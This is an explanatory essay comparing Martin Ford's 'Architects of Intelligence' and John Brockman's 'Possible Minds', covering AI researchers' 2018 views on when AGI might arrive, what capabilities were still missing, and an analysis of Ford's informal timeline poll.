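# Architects of Intelligence and Possible Minds: what AI researchers and thinkers said about AGI and its risks in 2018 and 2019

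## The two books and how they were made

*Architects of Intelligence*, published by Packt Publishing in November 2018, contains interviews by the futurist Martin Ford with 23 artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and entrepreneurs. *Possible Minds*, edited by Brockman (2019) and published by Penguin Press in February 2019, collects 25 essays by computer scientists, physicists, philosophers, psychologists, historians and others. Both books discuss at length artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with the general reasoning ability of a human, and the dangers it might bring. They came out about four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they record what prominent people were willing to say in print about AGI before most of the public had used a capable language model.

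### Ford's interviews

Ben Renow-Clarke, an acquisitions editor at the British technical publisher Packt, proposed the idea for *Architects of Intelligence* to Ford in late 2017. Ford had a degree in computer engineering, had founded a software company in Silicon Valley and had written *Rise of the Robots* (2015), a bestseller about automation and unemployment. He arranged and conducted the conversations between February and August 2018. Almost all lasted at least an hour, and some ran much longer. Packt's team then handled the transcription, edited the text for clarity and returned it to each interviewee, who could revise and expand it. Because of this process, Ford said he had "every confidence" that the printed words reflected the speakers' thoughts.

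The conversations were open-ended, and much of each one concerns the interviewee's own career and research, but Ford raised three subjects with everyone. One was the effect of AI on jobs and the economy. He had publicly argued that as AI took over nearly any routine, predictable task, in offices as well as factories, inequality would rise and some groups of workers might face outright unemployment. He also advised on a stock index named after his earlier book. His interviewees knew his view or could easily find it out, and this may have influenced those who agreed with him about jobs.

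He also asked everyone what obstacles to AGI remained and when researchers might overcome them. He asked for the year by which AGI would have a 50 percent chance of existing, and 18 of the 23 gave one, most of them anonymously.

The last subject was risk. The immediate problems Ford listed included the hacking of connected systems and racial or gender bias in some algorithms. He also discussed autonomous weapons, which several of his interviewees had publicly pledged never to develop. He called the possibility that a very intelligent machine might escape human control "much more futuristic and speculative", and wrote of "seemingly over-the-top" statements about this by people such as Elon Musk. To give the concern a fair hearing, he interviewed Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the most careful case for it.

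### AI in 2018, and the terms of the debate

Most of the advances that had brought AI to public attention by 2018 came from deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered artificial neural networks. A machine learning program derives its behaviour from data, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote. A neural network consists of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and the connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the network produces an answer, and the software compares it with the right one. An algorithm called backpropagation then works back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network gives mostly correct answers, even on new examples.

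Simple networks of this kind date from at least the 1950s. Most researchers abandoned them in the 1960s, but a small group kept working on them from the 1980s onwards. Its leading members were Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all of whom Ford interviewed. Faster computers and far larger datasets eventually made their methods practical. In 2012 a team of Hinton's graduate students at the University of Toronto won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years every large technology company had invested heavily in deep learning.

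The abilities of the resulting systems depended on how people trained them. In supervised learning, humans label each example in advance ("dog", "no dog"; "cancer", "no cancer"). This method was used for image recognition, medical image analysis and machine translation, and Ford estimated that it accounted for perhaps 95 percent of practical applications. It needed enormous amounts of labelled data. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error and receives a numerical reward for success. DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had used it to build AlphaGo, which defeated the best human players of the board game Go, and then AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Reinforcement learning needed a huge number of practice runs, so it suited games and simulations much better than the physical world.

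Unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data much as a child learns from its surroundings, was still mostly a hope. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence*, based on an interview with Ford on the day his book came out, reported that many of his interviewees named it as the most promising next step. Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and Baidu, pointed out that engineers taught a computer what a coffee mug was by showing it thousands of them, which no parent had ever done for a child.

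Language was a weak spot for AI, though accounts differed on how weak. Ford opened his book by describing devices that understood speech and translated "with ever-increasing fluency". Bengio was less positive in his interview. He said computers could read a great deal of text but had trouble understanding the words unless the sentences were tied to images, videos or physical objects. Researchers were working on this, sometimes with only a small subset of a language, but he warned that it would take time. He also thought machines lacked the grasp of cause and effect that lets people cope with situations quite unlike any they have met before.

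The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that the new AI was less than ten years old and moving so fast that present-tense remarks about what it "cannot do" went out of date almost at once. He made the comment for a later meeting of Brockman's group, and Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference* reproduces it. His caution applies to both books. Contributors were usually right about what the systems of 2018 could not do, but claiming that machines would still be unable to do it in thirty years required a separate argument.

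AGI was the goal against which people measured these systems, and Ford defined it loosely. His glossary defines it as "a true thinking machine" and treats "human-level AI" and "strong AI" as near-synonyms. He gives three fictional examples: HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Mr. Data from *Star Trek*, and C-3PO from *Star Wars*. He adds that each could pass the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. But a program might converse like a person and still be unable to learn a trade or run a laboratory. Ford listed no tasks, did not say whether the standard was an average person or an expert, and set no limit on cost. Two interviewees could therefore agree about the technology but name dates fifty years apart because they had different machines in mind. Large expert surveys have tried to define the goal more precisely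 as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the wording of that definition also varies from survey to survey.

A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI will arrive. Their 50 percent date, which Ford asked for, is the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to exist. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds humans in general intellectual ability. Ford thought it would probably follow soon after AGI, perhaps just through better hardware. It might come much sooner if an intelligent machine designed improved versions of itself, each better at the design work than the last. A fast takeoff is a rapid rise of this kind. The alignment problem, which many people in 2018 called the control problem, is how to make a highly capable AI pursue what people want and not some other objective. Those who worried most about it saw an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction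 or permanent loss of human control over the future.

### Brockman's essays and Wiener's warning

In *The Overdue Debate* (2019), Brockman traces his interest in the subject to 1965, when the composer John Cage invited him into a circle of artists who were discussing cybernetics. He later became a literary agent for scientists and founded Edge.org, an online forum where they write for the general public. Kirkus Reviews remarked that prominent thinkers were "not inclined to refuse" a request from a man in his position.

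He had already asked that circle about AI once. Edge asks its contributors one question a year, and for 2015 it was *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* The website carried 186 answers, and the book that followed, *What to Think About Machines That Think*, had 192 contributors, according to The Marginalian (2015). The question came with a prompt that mentioned superintelligence, existential risks and a recent warning from Stephen Hawking, according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro noted in *Edge Essay* (2015) that none of the contributors saw the other responses before submitting their own.

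*Possible Minds* had fewer authors and longer texts, of roughly seven to fifteen pages each, and its authors had been talking to one another. The fullest account of how it was made is in a pre-publication manuscript with the working title *Deep Thinking*, which the website Epstein Exposed (2025) posted from a release by the US House Oversight Committee. In it, Brockman dates the project to September 2016, when he gathered some of the eventual contributors in Connecticut. Dinners and discussions followed in London and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, along with a public event at London's City Hall. The twenty-five essays grew out of such conversations, so they are not independent judgements. Where two authors agree, one may have persuaded the other, but they also had the chance to hear objections before they wrote.

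The talk's starting point was Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), an American mathematician. His *Cybernetics* (1948) set out a theory of control by feedback, in which a device measures the effects of its actions and corrects itself, as the governor on a steam engine does. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) applied these ideas to society, in a dark tone. According to the physicist Seth Lloyd, whose essay opens the collection, Wiener foresaw that people would hand control of society to an artificial intelligence, which would then do them great harm. He also expected authoritarian governments to exploit computers, and democracies to grow more authoritarian in response. The historian George Dyson, whom Brockman quotes in the manuscript, says Wiener worried less about machines becoming more like humans than about institutions treating humans like machines. The first edition of *The Human Use of Human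 Beings* warned of a new fascism based on a governing machine. Wiener's colleagues objected, and in 1954 he issued a milder version without the original last chapter.

These summaries differ because Wiener had more than one fear. He worried about what powerful people might do with machines, and he also thought hard about a checkers program that had learned to beat Arthur Samuel, the man who wrote it. Selinger's (2019) review of the collection, *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, treats his interest in the program as an early form of the control problem. In *Possible Minds*, people who feared superintelligence and people who feared corporations both claimed him as a predecessor.

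Accounts differ on how much Brockman required his authors to draw on Wiener. According to a newspaper review excerpted in Edge's *Possible Minds* (2019), he asked all 25 to "riff off" Wiener's 1950 book, and Selinger describes Wiener's concerns as the guiding question. Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab, who is not among the essayists, mentions on his blog that Brockman invited him to read and discuss the book. But in the manuscript Brockman states that he commissioned the essays "with or without references to Wiener" and left the choice to each participant. Most likely, participants read Wiener for the meetings but could choose whether to refer to him in their essays. This fits the observation by Kirkus Reviews that most contributors, though not all, refer to him.

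Brockman gave the contributors two other prompts: Wallace Stevens's poem "Thirteen Ways of Looking at a Blackbird" and the parable of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. Morris confirms in a review of *Possible Minds* that both remained in the printed book. The prompts encourage variety and don't call for forecasts, so the essays can't be tallied as answers to a single question.

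### What an interview, a poll answer and an essay can show

An interview that its subject has approved is good evidence of what that person was ready to defend in public, but poorer evidence of their private doubts. Anyone who ran a laboratory or a company had reasons to soften a remark before it went to print, and readers cannot tell what somebody said aloud in the spring of 2018 from what they added later in writing. The great advantage of the format is that Ford could press people on questions that an essayist could have left out without anyone noticing. When he asked Bengio for a timescale, Bengio refused because "we have no clue", but then volunteered that AGI would not come within the next few years.

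Most of the guesses in Ford's poll were anonymous, so participants who turned out to be badly wrong would not be embarrassed. But readers cannot connect those guesses with a person or a reason. Some may also have been lightly held, since Ford had to coax them out of people and, "despite my best persuasive efforts", failed with five.

A commissioned essay is the best of these sources for an argument, because the author chose the premises and had room to develop them. It is a weak source for probabilities, and weaker still for anything the author left out. The programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn writes that continued progress in AI could set off a runaway process "that will likely kill everyone", but he gives no date for this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett writes that we need intelligent tools and not artificial conscious agents. This is advice about what to build, and it doesn't show when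 he expected AGI.

All of this material is open to selection bias, since Ford and Brockman each picked contributors by their own judgement, and the people they picked may not represent the wider field. One useful check is to compare what the same person said in each book. Three people contributed to both, as a comparison excerpted in Edge's *Possible Minds?* (2019) pointed out: the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Judea Pearl and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks was one of only two people who let Ford print their guess of when AGI would arrive under their own name, and he chose the year 2200. His essay for Brockman shows concerns that this distant date alone would not reveal. It describes the mess that existing machines had already made, including the way companies exploited personal data behind unreadable terms of use, and he thought this mess was worse than anything Wiener had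 feared.

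## The interviews on when AGI would come and what was missing

Only Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil put their names to a 50 percent date in Ford's poll. Several other interviewees discussed timing on the record and gave their reasons. Readers can't use these remarks to match them to the anonymous guesses, since a person may have told Ford one thing in the interview and another in private.

The table gives the answers of nine interviewees as Packt Publishing printed them. It runs roughly from the earliest dates to the latest and ends with the two who named no year.

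| Interviewee | Timing, as stated in 2018 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | 2029 | Chains of inference in language; everyday knowledge |
| Gary Marcus | 2030 with phenomenal luck, more likely 2050, at worst 2130 | Symbols, innate structure, common sense |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 100 years, for a machine that passes a two-hour Turing test | Reasoning; a general form of unsupervised learning |
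| Stuart Russell | Within his children's lifetime, when pressed | Reading for knowledge; planning over long timescales |
| Yann LeCun | 50 years, or perhaps 100 | Learning how the world works by observation |
| Andrew Ng | A good chance that it lies beyond his own lifetime | Learning from unlabelled data, among much else |
| Rodney Brooks | 2200 | Dexterity, memory of experience, hundreds of further algorithms |
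| Yoshua Bengio | No date, but not in the next few years | Cause and effect; language tied to real things |
| Demis Hassabis | Milestones, but no year | Abstract concepts that carry over to new tasks; language; symbol manipulation |

### Kurzweil's 2029 and Brooks's 2200

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who directed a language project at Google, had long predicted that AGI would arrive around 2029. In a 1989 book he gave a range of about ten years either side of that date, and in 1999 he settled on 2029 itself.

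Kurzweil argued that information technologies improve by repeated doubling, while the people working on them tend to project progress in a straight line. His favourite example was the human genome project. After seven years its scientists had collected 1 percent of the genome, and critics concluded that the project would take 700 years. But the amount collected was doubling every year, so seven more years would multiply it by 128, enough to finish. By his account, the project finished on that schedule. In AI, he told Ford, the computing power available for deep learning had doubled every three months over the past few years, compared with about once a year for computing in general.

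Ford objected that faster chips would not supply the missing ideas. Kurzweil answered that ideas compound too, because each new level of performance gives researchers ideas for reaching the next. He cited a study of a dozen classic engineering problems by the Obama administration's scientific advisers. Over ten years hardware had improved about a thousandfold, and in every case, he said, software had improved even more. He thought colleagues who doubted his date suffered from "engineer's pessimism", in which an engineer stuck on a hard problem imagines solving it alone, at the present pace, and forgets everyone else working on it.

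He also believed that the basic design was already known. In his theory, the outer layer of the human brain consists of about 300 million small modules that each recognise a pattern, arranged in a hierarchy where higher modules handle more abstract patterns. His team at Google built language software this way, using deep learning inside the modules, and he thought the approach was sufficient for AGI. He thought the main thing missing was the ability to draw several inferences in a row. On a reading test for eight-year-olds, a computer had failed to infer that a boy with muddy shoes had probably walked through mud, and that mud on the kitchen floor would make his mother angry. He argued that software that could make such inferences could gain the rest of its knowledge of the world by reading. He therefore accepted the Turing test as the test for AGI. He had a $20,000 bet with the software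 entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass it by 2029, under rules that allowed the judges hours of conversation.

Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He called Kurzweil's forecast "nonsense", according to Axios, and expected machines to be about as clever as a mouse by then.

Brooks didn't accept that exponential growth would continue, or that it applied to everything. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was slowing down. Gordon Moore's 1965 paper had warned that the rule did not cover such things as power storage, and Silicon Valley investors who forgot this had lost money on green technology. Brooks saw deep learning's success as luck. Backpropagation dated from the 1980s, when most researchers dismissed it along with perhaps a hundred other ideas. Its supporters needed thirty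 years to make it work well, and nobody could have known in advance that it would be the one to succeed. Brooks thought that biological intelligence relied on hundreds of algorithms. If so, AI needed hundreds more such successes, and nobody could predict when they would come.

Brooks had also spent his career watching demonstrations turn slowly into products. A car drove itself for ten miles along a freeway near Munich in 1987, yet in 2018 he still expected self-driving cars to take decades to become common in ordinary cities. Robot hands were further behind. Brooks had recently assembled some IKEA furniture, which he estimated took about 200 different dexterous actions. With months of work in a very restricted setting, his company's robots might manage a rough version of one of them. He called any AI program "an idiot savant living in a sea of now", and he knew of none with any memory of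 its own past or sense of a long-term goal. AlphaGo did not know that it was playing a game or that humans existed.

Brooks had written on his blog that AI was only 1 percent of the way to human intelligence, Axios reported. By Kurzweil's arithmetic, 1 percent is seven doublings from completion, so the two men could have agreed on how far the field had come and still given dates for AGI 171 years apart. The genome comparison is weak because biologists knew roughly how long the genome was and could count how much of it they had read. No one had a similar measure for intelligence, so no one could check whether the 1 percent was doubling. Brooks's date of 2200, which he told Ford was "just a guess", isn't well supported either. If no one can predict when the necessary algorithms will appear, the date is unknown.

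### Learning from the world

LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook, thought that other progress towards AGI would not matter much until machines could learn by observation, as babies do. Babies learn a great deal in their first months simply by looking, including that the world has three dimensions, that hidden objects still exist, and that things fall. They do this before they understand any words and while they can barely act on their surroundings. LeCun called this self-supervised learning and said that nobody knew how to make machines do it.

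LeCun used driving to illustrate how many trials reinforcement learning needs. A person can learn to drive in about 15 hours without an accident. A car that learned by the reinforcement learning methods of 2018 would have to go over a cliff perhaps 10,000 times before it learned not to. The person already has a mental model of the world and can predict what would happen at the edge of the cliff without trying it. LeCun said that most of what people learn goes into models like this, and that rewards play only a small part.

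His estimate of 50 or 100 years was largely an allowance for problems that no one had met yet. A breakthrough in self-supervised learning might take two years, plus another ten to make it work, or it might take ten or twenty years. But that was only "the first mountain", and he could not see how many more were behind it. He mentioned some likely later problems, such as giving machines motives that would make them behave properly around people. He had no doubt that AGI would come eventually.

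Bengio used the same image, which he credited to LeCun, but drew a different conclusion. He said researchers were nearing the top of one hill and could now see others. He refused to give Ford a date because nobody could say how many more hills there were.

The problem that interested him most was causality. He gave the example of a person who has never had a car accident but can imagine one and work out what to do. He thought a machine would have to act on the world and observe the results to gain that ability. Several laboratories, including his own in Montreal, were therefore placing software agents in virtual worlds, where the agents might also learn to connect words with things.

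Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities, had told Ford that AI could not progress without a causal model. Ford put this to Ng, who agreed that deep learning did not handle causality. Ng added that it failed to explain its decisions, learn well from small datasets or resist deliberate attempts to fool it. These weaknesses were not holding back the profitable projects he saw around him. His doubts about AGI came instead from seeing faster computers and more data, but no specific progress towards AGI. He thought the public heard about great advances in narrow systems, such as speech recognition and online advertising, and assumed that general intelligence was advancing just as fast.

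Hinton thought that part of the learning problem was easier than it seemed. Ordinary supervised algorithms can train a program to predict each next word in a long text without human labels, because the text supplies the right answers. He suggested that a child wandering about the house learns in much the same way, by predicting what will happen next and seeing whether it does. He still counted the lack of a general form of unsupervised learning among the main obstacles to AGI. He expected reasoning to come late in machines because it had come late in evolution, on top of brain systems that served perception and movement. For example, he expected neural networks to become much better than people at interpreting medical images while remaining far worse at reasoning about them.

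Hassabis, whose company DeepMind had AGI as its stated goal, was more confident about the method. He thought reinforcement learning would probably be sufficient for general intelligence if researchers could scale it up enough, because the brain uses a version of it. Dopamine neurons track the errors in the brain's predictions, and connections strengthen accordingly. Even a child's apparently aimless play might follow rewards of this kind, since the brain finds novelty and new information rewarding. He said the example of the brain helped him decide when to persist. Without it, a team whose system did not scale could not tell whether another two years of work would be worthwhile. This is a reasonable argument that the goal can be reached, but it doesn't show how long the work will take. When Ford asked about the remaining hurdles, Hassabis named several and said DeepMind was "a long way from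 all of those".

### Reading a textbook and planning a day

Russell was less impressed by deep learning than Hassabis was, but he thought many of the ideas needed for AGI already existed. Logicians had worked out how to represent knowledge and reason with it long before computers existed. More recently, researchers had developed probabilistic programming, in which people write down what they know about a subject, including what they are unsure of, and the software combines this with data to reach conclusions. Russell's group had used the method to help monitor the nuclear test-ban treaty. The programmers described how seismic waves travel through the earth, where the detectors are and how much noise they pick up. The system then worked out from the raw signals which events had occurred that day and where, and could help identify possible nuclear explosions.

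One thing still missing was a way to turn ordinary language into this kind of usable knowledge. Russell proposed a test in which a machine would read a chemistry textbook and then solve proper exam problems that weren't multiple choice, showing its derivations. If it did so in a principled way, it should be able to move on to physics and biology.

The other gap was in planning. AlphaZero could look 20 or sometimes 30 moves ahead in a board game. A person typing one paragraph sends tens of millions of commands to the muscles, so looking 30 commands ahead would cover only a few milliseconds. People manage because they plan in large units, such as flying to Paris tomorrow, and fill in the smaller steps as they go. Engineers could give a machine a set of large units, but they did not know how to make it invent its own.

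Russell expected AGI sooner than LeCun did, partly because he thought he could describe what was missing and because other researchers already had some idea of the solutions. He said AI researchers had made about a dozen conceptual breakthroughs of similar size in the previous sixty years, or about one every five years. He expected the pace to increase because the field had far more people and money than before.

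Russell refused to give a date, because the breakthroughs he was waiting for had "nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". Kurzweil took almost the opposite position. To show how badly experts can misjudge when a breakthrough will come, Russell told a story from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading figure in the field, declared that no one would ever extract energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read the speech the next morning and was annoyed by it. By Russell's count, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction about 16 hours after Rutherford spoke.

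The story is a good warning against saying "never", but it is less useful for predicting when a technology will arrive, because the first reactor did not run until December 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea. When Ford pressed him, Russell said he expected AGI within his children's lifetime, and admitted that this was a hedge, since medicine might lengthen their lives.

### Symbols and innate structure

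Marcus came to AI from psychology, where he had studied how children learn language. He later founded a machine learning company and sold it to Uber. He believed that deep learning could not apply an abstract rule to something completely new, and that the brain can do so because of structure present very early in life.

Marcus's oldest example was the English past tense. A child can memorize "sang" as the past tense of "sing", and the resemblance helps with "ring" and "rang". A neural network does this well because it works by similarity. But a speaker who comes across the verb "to rouge" for the first time still says "rouged", even without knowing any word that sounds like it. Marcus concluded that people also have a rule, "add -ed", that works on any verb. In computing terms, the rule contains a variable that stands for the verb, and symbol manipulation means operating on such variables.

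He found signs of the same ability in babies. In a 1999 experiment, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to made-up phrases such as "la ta ta" and "ga na na". They then heard new syllables, some in the same pattern ("wo fe fe") and some in a different one ("wo fe wo"), and looked longer when the pattern changed. Because the syllables were new, the babies could not have been responding only to sounds they remembered. The result is good evidence that infants notice abstract patterns, but it doesn't show that a better-designed neural network could never learn to notice them.

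Marcus compared this with failures of deep learning. A DeepMind program playing the video game Breakout appeared to have discovered the clever strategy of knocking a hole through a wall and trapping the ball behind it. When someone moved the paddle up three pixels, the program's play collapsed. Google's captioning software described a parking sign covered in stickers as a refrigerator full of food and drinks. Marcus thought systems like these had memorised particular situations and had no concept of a wall or a sign.

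Marcus wanted engineers to build some basic knowledge into machines, such as that objects move along continuous paths and do not vanish at random. LeCun believed babies learned some of these facts by watching, but Marcus doubted that a learner could get started without them. If things could appear anywhere at any moment, he said, it could learn nothing from experience. He also wanted machines to have the common sense that nobody writes down because everyone has it, such as that toasters are smaller than cars.

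He said that any honest estimate of when AGI would arrive needed a confidence interval, and he gave Ford dates a century apart. He was optimistic because so many people and so much money were now devoted to the problem, though he warned that money guaranteed nothing.

### The dispute over hybrid systems

Ford repeatedly asked whether neural networks could reach AGI alone or whether engineers would have to combine them with symbolic AI. Symbolic AI, which dominated the field for decades, stores facts and rules as strings of symbols and derives new strings from them, as a logician does. Hinton had challenged this approach since he was a student in the 1970s, when most AI researchers thought studying neural networks to understand intelligence was like studying transistors to understand software.

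Hinton told Ford that the symbolic school had made "a very naive mistake". Its members saw that symbols such as words go into a mind and come out of it, and assumed that the mind must use symbols all the way through. Hinton thought that everything in between was large patterns of neural activity. He compared supporters of hybrid systems to people in the car industry who have always built petrol engines, admit that electric motors have become very good, and then propose using one to inject petrol into the engine. He said the symbolic school likewise wanted deep learning as a "low-level servant" that would feed information to the kind of reasoning program it had always built.

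The joke works only if symbolic reasoning is the outdated part, which is what the two sides disagreed about. Marcus was happy to keep deep learning for classifying patterns, but he thought it captured only half of perception. In one study, researchers put a sticker of a psychedelic toaster next to a banana, and a deep learning system classified the picture as a toaster with high confidence. A person sees a banana and a strange sticker, because people interpret what they see using what they know. People can write down much of that knowledge in sentences or mathematics, and Marcus regarded symbolic logic as the best available tool for using it. He said he would accept another tool if somebody found one.

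Russell also argued that deep learning can be an inefficient way to represent things. He described a deep learning system as a kind of circuit, and said nobody writes payroll software as a circuit because it would be billions of pages long and impossible to alter. A programming language can express the same thing compactly. He pointed to successful systems that already mixed methods. AlphaZero learned to judge positions but used classical techniques to control its search through possible moves, and Libratus, a champion poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, combined several algorithms. Ng's company regularly used deep learning alongside older computer vision tools when a client had little data, though he expected neural networks to win out in the long term. Hybrids were therefore already in practical use in 2018, despite Hinton's criticism of them. Hinton's broader claim, that human-level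 reasoning would come from networks that had learned it, was still unresolved.

Bengio and LeCun agreed with Hinton about the goal but were more willing to discuss structure. When Ford suggested that newborn babies must have more than "raw neurons working on pixels", since they can recognise faces, Bengio told him he was wrong. Bengio said the neurons were raw, but evolution had wired them to respond to a round shape with two dots in it, and designers of neural networks did something similar when they chose an architecture. LeCun said everyone accepted the need for some structure, and that his own best-known invention, the convolutional network, had it built in because it searches every part of an image for the same small patterns. He suspected that AGI would need little more structure than that, because the brain's cortex looks much the same all over.

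Kurzweil sided with the networks for a different reason. He argued that a network that is certain enough of its judgement behaves as if it were following a rule and can still cope with exceptions, while a system made of rules can't imitate a network. His evidence was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to enter common sense into a computer by hand, which had accumulated so many rules that fixing one thing broke three others. Marcus also thought Cyc had not worked very well, but he believed it had tackled the right problem, and he had hopes for a new attempt at the Allen Institute for AI. Bengio expected common sense to emerge from learning, without anyone entering it by hand.

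Even so, these people agreed on more than their tone suggested. Bengio wanted neural networks to reason and plan, and Hassabis listed symbol manipulation among DeepMind's milestones. They mainly disagreed about whether a network could learn these skills from data or someone would have to build in the mechanisms for them. Some of the argument was about professional standing. LeCun said the field had not been receptive to Marcus's view because he criticised deep learning without contributing to it, and Axios reported that deep learning enthusiasts ridiculed the alternatives.

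The researchers' views of deep learning did not determine their timelines. Marcus, the sharpest critic of deep learning in the table, thought AGI would most likely arrive in 2050, while LeCun, one of deep learning's inventors, thought it might take at least 50 years, or until about 2068.

### What lay behind the dates

The figures are hard to compare partly because Ford did not ask everyone the same question. He asked Brooks for a year with a 50 percent chance, but asked Russell and Ng whether they expected AGI in their lifetimes. Hinton rejected the question in its usual form because he expected advanced AI to consist of communities of systems that shared what they had learned, rather than single, general-purpose machines like Commander Data from *Star Trek*. Ford then asked when one system or several might pass a two-hour Turing test, and Hinton answered 10 to 100 years. He said there was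 "a reasonable amount of probability" of success within that range, so its midpoint is not his 50 percent date. He thought success by the end of the next decade, roughly Kurzweil's deadline, had a very small probability.

They also disagreed about what would count as success. Kurzweil thought a machine that could converse like a person for several hours would have the full range of human intelligence. LeCun thought the Turing test was too easy to trick, and said that orangutans are nearly as clever as people but have no language. Asked in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) when computers would be as capable as the brain, Brooks changed the question to cover machines "as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and answered that they were well over 100 years away. A year later, he similarly told Ford that an AGI equivalent to a human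 would need full awareness. These different standards account for part of the gap between Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Brooks's of 2200.

The same article gives a rough check on whether these opinions had changed. Kurzweil said 2029 there too. Marcus told IEEE Spectrum that machines might need 20 to 50 years to read and reason as fluently as people, or until between 2037 and 2067. The 2050 date he gave Ford falls within that range, but the earliest and latest dates he gave Ford were much further apart. He may have become less certain or been thinking of a broader set of abilities.

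Most of the obstacles people named came from their own fields. Brooks built robots and stressed dexterity, Marcus had studied children's language and stressed rules, and Russell worked on knowledge and planning. David Ferrucci, who had led the team behind IBM's quiz-winning program Watson, was trying to reach more general intelligence through language understanding at his start-up. Experts may choose a problem because they have good reason to think it is the important one, or they may overrate it because they meet its difficulties every day, as Kurzweil suspected. We can't tell from the interviews which explanation is right, but together the interviewees named many more obstacles than any one of them did.

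Different definitions explain only some of the disagreement. Ford also asked several of the same people when someone in a busy city could call a driverless car and have it take them wherever they wanted. Four of them had the same kind of journey in mind, and prototypes were already on the road, but their estimates ranged from a few years to several decades. Russell thought the world would be lucky to have this in five years. Marcus said at least ten, because streets like Manhattan's require a driver to reason about what other people are doing. Ng expected cars on carefully mapped routes almost at once, but thought driving in general conditions might be several decades away. Brooks called five years "totally unrealistic" and also spoke of decades.

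## The poll of 18 guesses, set beside larger surveys

The results of Ford's poll take up two pages at the end of *Architects of Intelligence*. He called the poll "very informal", but he calculated the average guess, 2099, and compared it with other surveys.

Ford worded his question in two ways. In the book's introduction, as Packt Publishing printed it, he asks in which year human-level AI "might be achieved", with a probability of 50 percent. In the results chapter, he writes that he asked for a best guess at a date when there would be "at least a 50 percent probability" that AGI "will have been achieved". The second wording covers the whole period up to a date, which is what a 50 percent date means, but someone who heard the first might have named the single most likely year. The words "at least" also let a cautious person correctly name a later date, because anyone who gives AGI a 50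 percent chance by 2060 also gives it at least that chance by 2100. Readers can't tell which wording each interviewee heard.

### The guesses and their averages

Kurzweil gave the earliest of the 18 guesses and Brooks the latest.

| Year | Years from 2018 | Number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 11 | 1 (Kurzweil) |
| 2036 | 18 | 1 |
| 2038 | 20 | 1 |
| 2040 | 22 | 1 |
| 2068 | 50 | 3 |
| 2080 | 62 | 1 |
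| 2088 | 70 | 1 |
| 2098 | 80 | 2 |
| 2118 | 100 | 3 |
| 2168 | 150 | 2 |
| 2188 | 170 | 1 |
| 2200 | 182 | 1 (Brooks) |

Ford's arithmetic is correct. The 18 predicted waits for AGI add up to 1,465 years, an average of about 81, which gives a mean date of 2099. The median is 2093, halfway between the ninth and tenth guesses, 2088 and 2098.

A wait can't be shorter than zero but has no upper limit, so a few very late guesses can pull the mean upwards. The geometric mean reduces this effect by treating each doubling of the wait as an equal step, so the step from 10 years to 20 counts the same as the step from 100 to 200. Multiplying the 18 waits together and taking the eighteenth root gives about 62 years, or 2080. Three ordinary ways of averaging the same guesses give results up to 19 years apart, all in the last quarter of the century.

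None of these averages shows the large gap in the guesses. Four people expected AGI by 2040, and nobody else chose a year before 2068. The other 14 guesses span 132 years. Ford summed up the group as seeing AGI "at least 50 years away, and perhaps 100 or more". Fourteen of the 18 guesses were at least 50 years away, and seven of those were at least a century away.

The guesses are also much rougher than dates such as 2068 and 2118 make them look. Thirteen of the 18 are an exact multiple of ten years from 2018, and three more, 2040, 2080 and 2200, are round calendar years. Only 2029 and 2036 are neither. Most people probably gave an answer like "fifty years" or "a hundred years", and Ford added the number to 2018. Eight of the guesses are exactly 50, 100 or 150 years away. A researcher who says "a hundred years" may only mean that AGI is a very long way off, so a difference of a decade between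 two averages of such answers means little.

People's answers may also have depended on how the subject came up. Marcus favoured 2050 in his interview, but no one in the poll guessed that year. Either he was among those who declined to guess, or he gave Ford a different year when asked for a 50 percent date.

### The five who declined

Ford left the five people who refused to guess out of his averages. With their answers included, the median would be the twelfth of 23 in order. If all five had said 12 years, close to Kurzweil's figure, the median would be 2068. If all five had named a year after 2200, it would be 2118. The median for the full panel must therefore lie between those two years, whatever the five believed.

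The mean is less robust. Five more answers of 12 years would have lowered it to 2084, but five distant dates could have raised it by any amount, and a single "never" would have left it undefined.

Ford reported that many interviewees pointed to an unknown number of obstacles on the way to AGI. Someone who refuses to guess a date for this reason doesn't strongly believe that AGI is near, but may not strongly believe that it is far away either. The refusals suggest that about a fifth of a very expert group thought the question had no useful answer, and they should not be counted as late dates.

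### Why 2099 is not the group's 50 percent date

Ford got 2099 by averaging dates, so it may not be the year by which the group as a whole gave AGI an even chance. To find that year, an interviewer would have to ask each person how likely AGI was by 2030, by 2040 and so on, average the answers for each year, and see when the average reached 50 percent.

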